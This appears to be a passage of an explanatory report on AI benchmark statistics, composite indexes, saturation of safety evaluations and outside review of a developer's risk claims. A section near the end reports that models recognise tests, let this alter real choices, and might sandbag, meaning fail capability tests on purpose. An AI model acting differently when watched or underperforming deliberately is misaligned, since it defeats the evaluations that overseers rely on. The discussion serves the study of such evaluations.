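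(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

Ten unrelated benchmarks would give 10%, and ten with correlations of 0.8 would give 82%.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a strong general factor in early models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyzed models from Llama 2 to DeepSeek R1, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger set of results from Artificial Analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) focused on frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the data behind the ECI.

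| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | A frontier snapshot | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |

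The studies use different methods, so these shares are only roughly comparable. Epoch AI's figure may be lower because it used a wider range of tests, including video and computer use, and because it had to estimate many missing scores. In all five analyses, one factor is still much larger than any other.

A large factor doesn't rule out smaller ones. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation in its data, but that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI found a borderline second factor. Models that scored high on it were relatively strong at computer use and other agent tasks, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models.

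### Does the factor survive among the leaders?

These analyses may mostly be detecting that strong models beat weak ones. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and an independent skill specific to that test, and the standard deviation of each skill across models stays fixed at 1. The table shows how the main factor shrinks as the models become more alike in general ability.

| Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between two tests | Main factor's share on ten tests |
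|---|---|---|
| 3 (weak and strong models together) | 0.90 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 0.5 (leaders only) | 0.20 | 28% |

Epoch AI similarly warns that its own correlations make benchmarks look more alike than they are for current models, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Krakauer divided the models by release period and found that the main factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. This fits the idea that leading models have become more specialized, but four models are far too few to show it. With four models, the main factor must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, and it usually explains much more. The drop may also reflect saturation. The best models were already close to the ceiling on three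 of the four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval), where the remaining differences are mostly noise, and this weakens correlations even if models have not specialized.

The 79% in *One Capability or Many?* is better evidence that the factor persists in current models. Its relevance to the leading models depends on how much the models in the snapshot differ in capability, since recent releases range from small, cheap models to the best available.

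Results from October 2026 show more directly that the leaders have different strengths. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran models on nine tests for version 5 of its Intelligence Index, and six models came first on at least one. Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 research tasks in the same kind of environment, it scored 34% against GPT-6 Astra's 63%, a gap of about 3.6 standard errors. Kimi's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is less certain, because that test has 66 tasks, few enough that a weaker model could easily come first by chance.

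It is also unclear why the general factor exists. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability drives all the scores, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar scores, but abilities that developers haven't worked on would improve only under the deep explanation. METR's finding that models still did badly at some tasks requiring judgment is weak evidence for the contingent explanation.

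A single number is therefore good for separating weak models from strong ones and for tracking progress over years, but it is a poor basis for choosing among the leading models. These analyses also cover only capability scores, so they are not evidence that cost or consistency follows the same factor.

### How an index combines nine tests

To report one number, an evaluator has to decide how much each test counts. The table shows the weights in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, where each of four categories makes up 25% of the total.

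| Category | Test | Weight | Leader in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
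| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The tests need a common scale before anyone can average them. Most give a percentage, but AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, produces a rating like Arena's. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. Because the test has an official weight of 15%, a gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the total. If the company had divided by 1,000, the same gain would add twice as much with the same official weight.

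The spread of scores matters for the same reason. If all the leading models score between 97% and 99% on a test with a 10% weight, the test can change the gap between any two models' totals by at most 0.2 points. A saturated test therefore takes up weight but has little effect on the ranking. That is a good reason to remove it, as Artificial Analysis (2026) did with GPQA Diamond in September.

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. (Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, according to its Artificial Analysis page.) Several of the tests are short, so the choice of tasks could give each total a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, before counting any noise from AA-Briefcase. An unpaired comparison might then need a gap of about four points to separate two models, so the top three were close to a tie.

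Their order also depended on the weights. In the science category, Astra averaged about 67% and Opus 60%, while Opus was ahead on the other three categories combined. Raising the weight of science from 25% to roughly 35%, and shrinking the other categories in proportion, would have put Astra first. The exact weight at which Astra overtakes Opus is uncertain because the published totals are rounded.

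The choice of tests had a larger effect on open-weight models. The best of them trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the index and by 12 on version 5. Anyone who didn't notice that the tests had changed would have thought open-weight models had suddenly fallen behind.

### Averages, profiles and minimum standards

Suppose system A scores 80 on coding and 50 on legal work, while system B scores 60 and 68.

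| Rule | System A | System B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 65 | 64 | A |
| 40% coding, 60% legal work | 62 | 64.8 | B |
| At least 55 on both | Fails | Passes | B |
| At least 75 on coding | Passes | Fails | A |

The two averages are equal when coding has a weight of about 47%, so neither system is clearly better for someone who values coding and legal work about equally. If one system were better at both, it would rank first under any weights.

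An average is useful when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, as when tracking progress across the whole field or choosing a general assistant for staff with varied work. The weights should match the work the model will do. For example, Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for professions such as law and finance, and weights each capability by how often it appears in tasks from that profession.

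Profiles are better for matching a system to a particular job. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 on the index overall but 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science. Someone buying for an office should read those results very differently from someone buying for a laboratory. A profile also lets buyers apply their own weights to the categories.

Cost is best reported separately, because the value of an extra point depends on the buyer. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task on the index and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27. At low effort, Opus cost $0.98 but scored 35, 20 points below Sol. A table with one score per model doesn't show this trade-off between cost and score.

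Minimum standards suit decisions about whether to use a system at all, when no strength can compensate for a certain failure. A hospital might require a low rate of dangerous errors before it compares anything else. But standards need a margin for noise, and each added standard raises the risk of rejecting a good system. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent standards, it has a 77% chance of passing them all.

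A buyer can also use these methods in sequence, first rejecting systems that fail an essential standard, then comparing the profiles of the rest, and using an average only if more than one system remains.

### More measures, more ways to look good

Every additional measure gives a developer another result to advertise or leave out. In October, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot could each have truthfully advertised a first place on at least one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index.

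Some of these wins are due to chance. If two models are equally good on 20 unrelated measures, each will come out ahead on about ten, and a developer that publishes only the ten its model won will seem to have won everywhere. Even with significance tests at the usual 5% threshold, a given model has about a 40% chance of "significantly" beating its equal on at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.975²⁰). Real benchmarks are correlated, so the probability is lower, but it still rises with the number of measures.

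Epoch AI notes that Google launched Gemini 3 with a table showing it ahead on 19 diverse benchmarks. A broad lead like this is plausible because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others (the general factor). But readers can't tell from such a table which other tests the company ran, though the table is no evidence that Google hid worse results.

A single total leaves less room to report only favorable results, but whoever builds it can still choose weights that favor a model. The safest arrangement is for an independent evaluator to set the tests and weights before seeing a model's results, run every model on every test, and publish the separate scores with the total. The report should note any missing score, because leaving that test out of the average would reward a developer for skipping the test on which its model does worst.

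## What happens when tests used for safety decisions saturate?

Developers test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research. A low score is useful because it supports the claim that the model can't. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, lists dangerous capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, and the company publishes its test results in a system card, a report that accompanies each new model. Once models score high on such a test, the company has to base its decision about safeguards on other evidence.

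### Why a low score is more informative

These tests are usually much easier than the dangerous activity itself. A model that fails basic questions about viruses is unlikely to be much help to someone working with them, but one that passes may still lack other abilities the work requires.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass a test 95% of the time, and models without it pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a fail lowers the probability from 20% to 3%, but a pass raises it only to 28%. If models without the ability improve until they also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability at 20%.

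A low score is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the test measured the best the model can do. Some models refuse to answer dangerous questions, so Anthropic ran several biology tests on versions without the usual safeguards. Results also depend on the scaffold. On one AI research task, Claude Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one.

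### A virology test on which models beat experts

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice questions that include images. Experts who took it averaged 22.1%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Claude Opus 5 scored 55% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 59%. Opus 5 had scored higher than Mythos 5 on an older version of the test software, so the differences between the models mean little.

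The scores are far from 100%, but the test stopped being useful for ruling out expert-level knowledge once models passed 22.1%. A safety test can therefore stop being useful for its purpose long before models reach the maximum score. Anthropic's AI research tasks had the same problem. One task measures how many times faster a model can make a piece of code run, and this speed-up has no fixed maximum. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists a 399-fold speed-up for that model and 190-fold for Opus 4.6. The task still distinguished the models, but Mythos Preview had beaten the best human result on every task in the set.

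The VCT scores are good evidence that a model can answer specialized questions that many experts get wrong, although the comparison depends on which experts were tested. They don't show that someone using the model could get the materials, do the laboratory work or notice when an answer is wrong. Suppose a project has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole project has about a 3% chance. If a model's knowledge makes one step certain, the project's chance of success doubles, but only to about 6%.

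### Which tests Anthropic has called saturated

Anthropic used AI research tasks to rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher. In February, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had roughly reached the score limits the company had set for these tasks. The table shows how Anthropic handled this and later cases.

| Model | Tests | Result | What Anthropic did |
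|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research tasks | Roughly at the limits | Relied on staff impressions and a survey |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cybersecurity | About 100% on Cybench, 66% on CyberGym | Planned harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | AI research tasks | Not run | Relied on daily use and measures of research speed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | VCT and two long virology tasks | Above the limits on all three | Treated the model as able to help make known weapons |
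| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Simulated influence campaigns | In the range for a higher risk tier | Called the result inconclusive |

Anthropic said Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cybersecurity tests, although 66% on CyberGym is well below the maximum. In the Cybench figure, a task counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 30 attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task would therefore pass it with 96% probability. This rule is sensible when an attacker can keep trying, but it also makes scores reach the ceiling early.

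The company treated two unclear results differently. In biology, it wasn't fully sure whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold, so it applied the matching safeguards. It called the influence result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. These limitations are good reasons not to conclude that the model can manipulate real people, but they aren't evidence that it can't.

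### Trials of how much a model helps people

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a model's help, so it is a more direct test of potential real-world harm than a quiz. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and its users made slightly more critical errors, some of which would have made the laboratory protocols fail. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its higher biological threshold, but said the case was less clear than it would like.

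Small trials can easily miss a real effect. With ten people in each group, a difference between the groups' averages must be roughly 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A trial that finds no significant benefit therefore rules out a benefit large enough to be dangerous only if the trial's margin of error is small enough. Trials also take a lot of work, and Anthropic may skip them for models that don't advance the frontier.

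To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group ran an exercise with five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. This suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the generalists lacked. But every team used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it.

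Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a similar exercise from Anthropic's November system card. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These estimates are weaker evidence of time saved than a comparison with teams that had no model.

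### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they receive. They rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Biologists gave it a median of 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3 on this scale), and a third gave it 0.

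No expert has given any model a 4, which supports Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. The experts also reported that the model seldom produced new ideas and that its plans were too optimistic. But with so few experts and ratings ranging from 0 to 3, the result depends heavily on who takes part. It also depends on how well they use the model, because those who challenged its advice caught more of its errors.

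### A survey of 16 employees

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied mainly on an employee survey because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could fully automate an entry-level research job. None thought it could with current or near-future scaffolds, but some thought it could with a sufficiently powerful one.

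METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample, 0 out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff holding the opposite view. METR's more serious objection is that the survey asked about AI doing a researcher's whole job, although AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do that.

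Asking staff how much faster they work wouldn't settle the matter either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress would require researchers to work about ten times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power and because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. That is roughly consistent with doubled progress, but under modestly different assumptions the same speed-up would imply a quite different rate.

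### Outside review

Outside reviewers can check a company's reasoning against private data. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

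METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report could hardly have known how close the figures were. Such reviews are limited because the company decides what reviewers may see and publish.

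### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows both the value of private access and the work it requires. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

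The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that earlier Claude models may have been better than their scores implied, which would make Anthropic's progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

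METR's overall estimate was a rough doubling, but only for well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the index may become less reliable just as the company needs it more.

Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold depends partly on the threshold's wording. Cotra says the current policy requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed this line. But in the September system card, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling "attributable" to AI. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone accounts for about 1.7-fold, short of a doubling. Anthropic wrote in a filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

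Readers can't settle this disagreement by checking METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have ended the disagreement.

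Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusion, which makes it less likely that the redactions were meant to hide bad news. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed their work. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let someone else check METR's judgment without giving the details to Anthropic's competitors.

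### Models that recognize tests

Using a test to predict ordinary behavior also assumes that a model behaves the same way in both settings, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this recognition from models' internal states during behavioral tests. In 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

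The percentages don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the effect. In a test of behavior, a model might behave more carefully than it would in use. In a test of dangerous abilities, it might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the earlier example, if models with the ability deliberately failed a tenth of the tests they could pass, a fail would leave an 8% chance, rather than 3%, that the model had the ability.

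Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. For Opus 4.6, the company also tried suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested, both in behavioral tests and on a biology test. Repeating such experiments for each new model could show how much a model's results change when it recognizes that it is being tested, provided the suppression doesn't impair the model in other ways.

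### New tests or precaution?

One response to saturation is to build new tests with clear thresholds. Without clear thresholds, a company can find a reason to approve each slightly better model. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the higher biological threshold, but asks what number would have made Anthropic decide otherwise. He disputes Anthropic's decision, made days after METR's report, that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research.

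Numerical thresholds don't settle every dispute, though. The research threshold is already defined as a doubling, but people still disagree about what must have doubled and how much of the change is due to AI. New tests can also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA to get past suppliers' screening, because its automatic grader can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might.

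The other response is to assume that a model has a dangerous ability once tests can't rule it out. Anthropic did this for the ability to help people with known biological weapons. It also promised to publish a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that this safeguard would not depend on a subjective judgment about capabilities.

Precaution also has drawbacks. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, so they block some harmless requests. Filters also do little against the risks of automated AI research, because the developer itself is the main user. For those risks, precaution has to take another form, such as tighter security or a published case that the company has controlled the main risks.

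The two responses work better together. If developers had to apply safeguards as soon as a test could no longer rule out an ability, and keep them until a harder test could, they would have a strong reason to pay for harder tests. They would also have a reason to choose tests that their models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability, so someone outside the company would need to approve the new test before the developer removed the safeguards.
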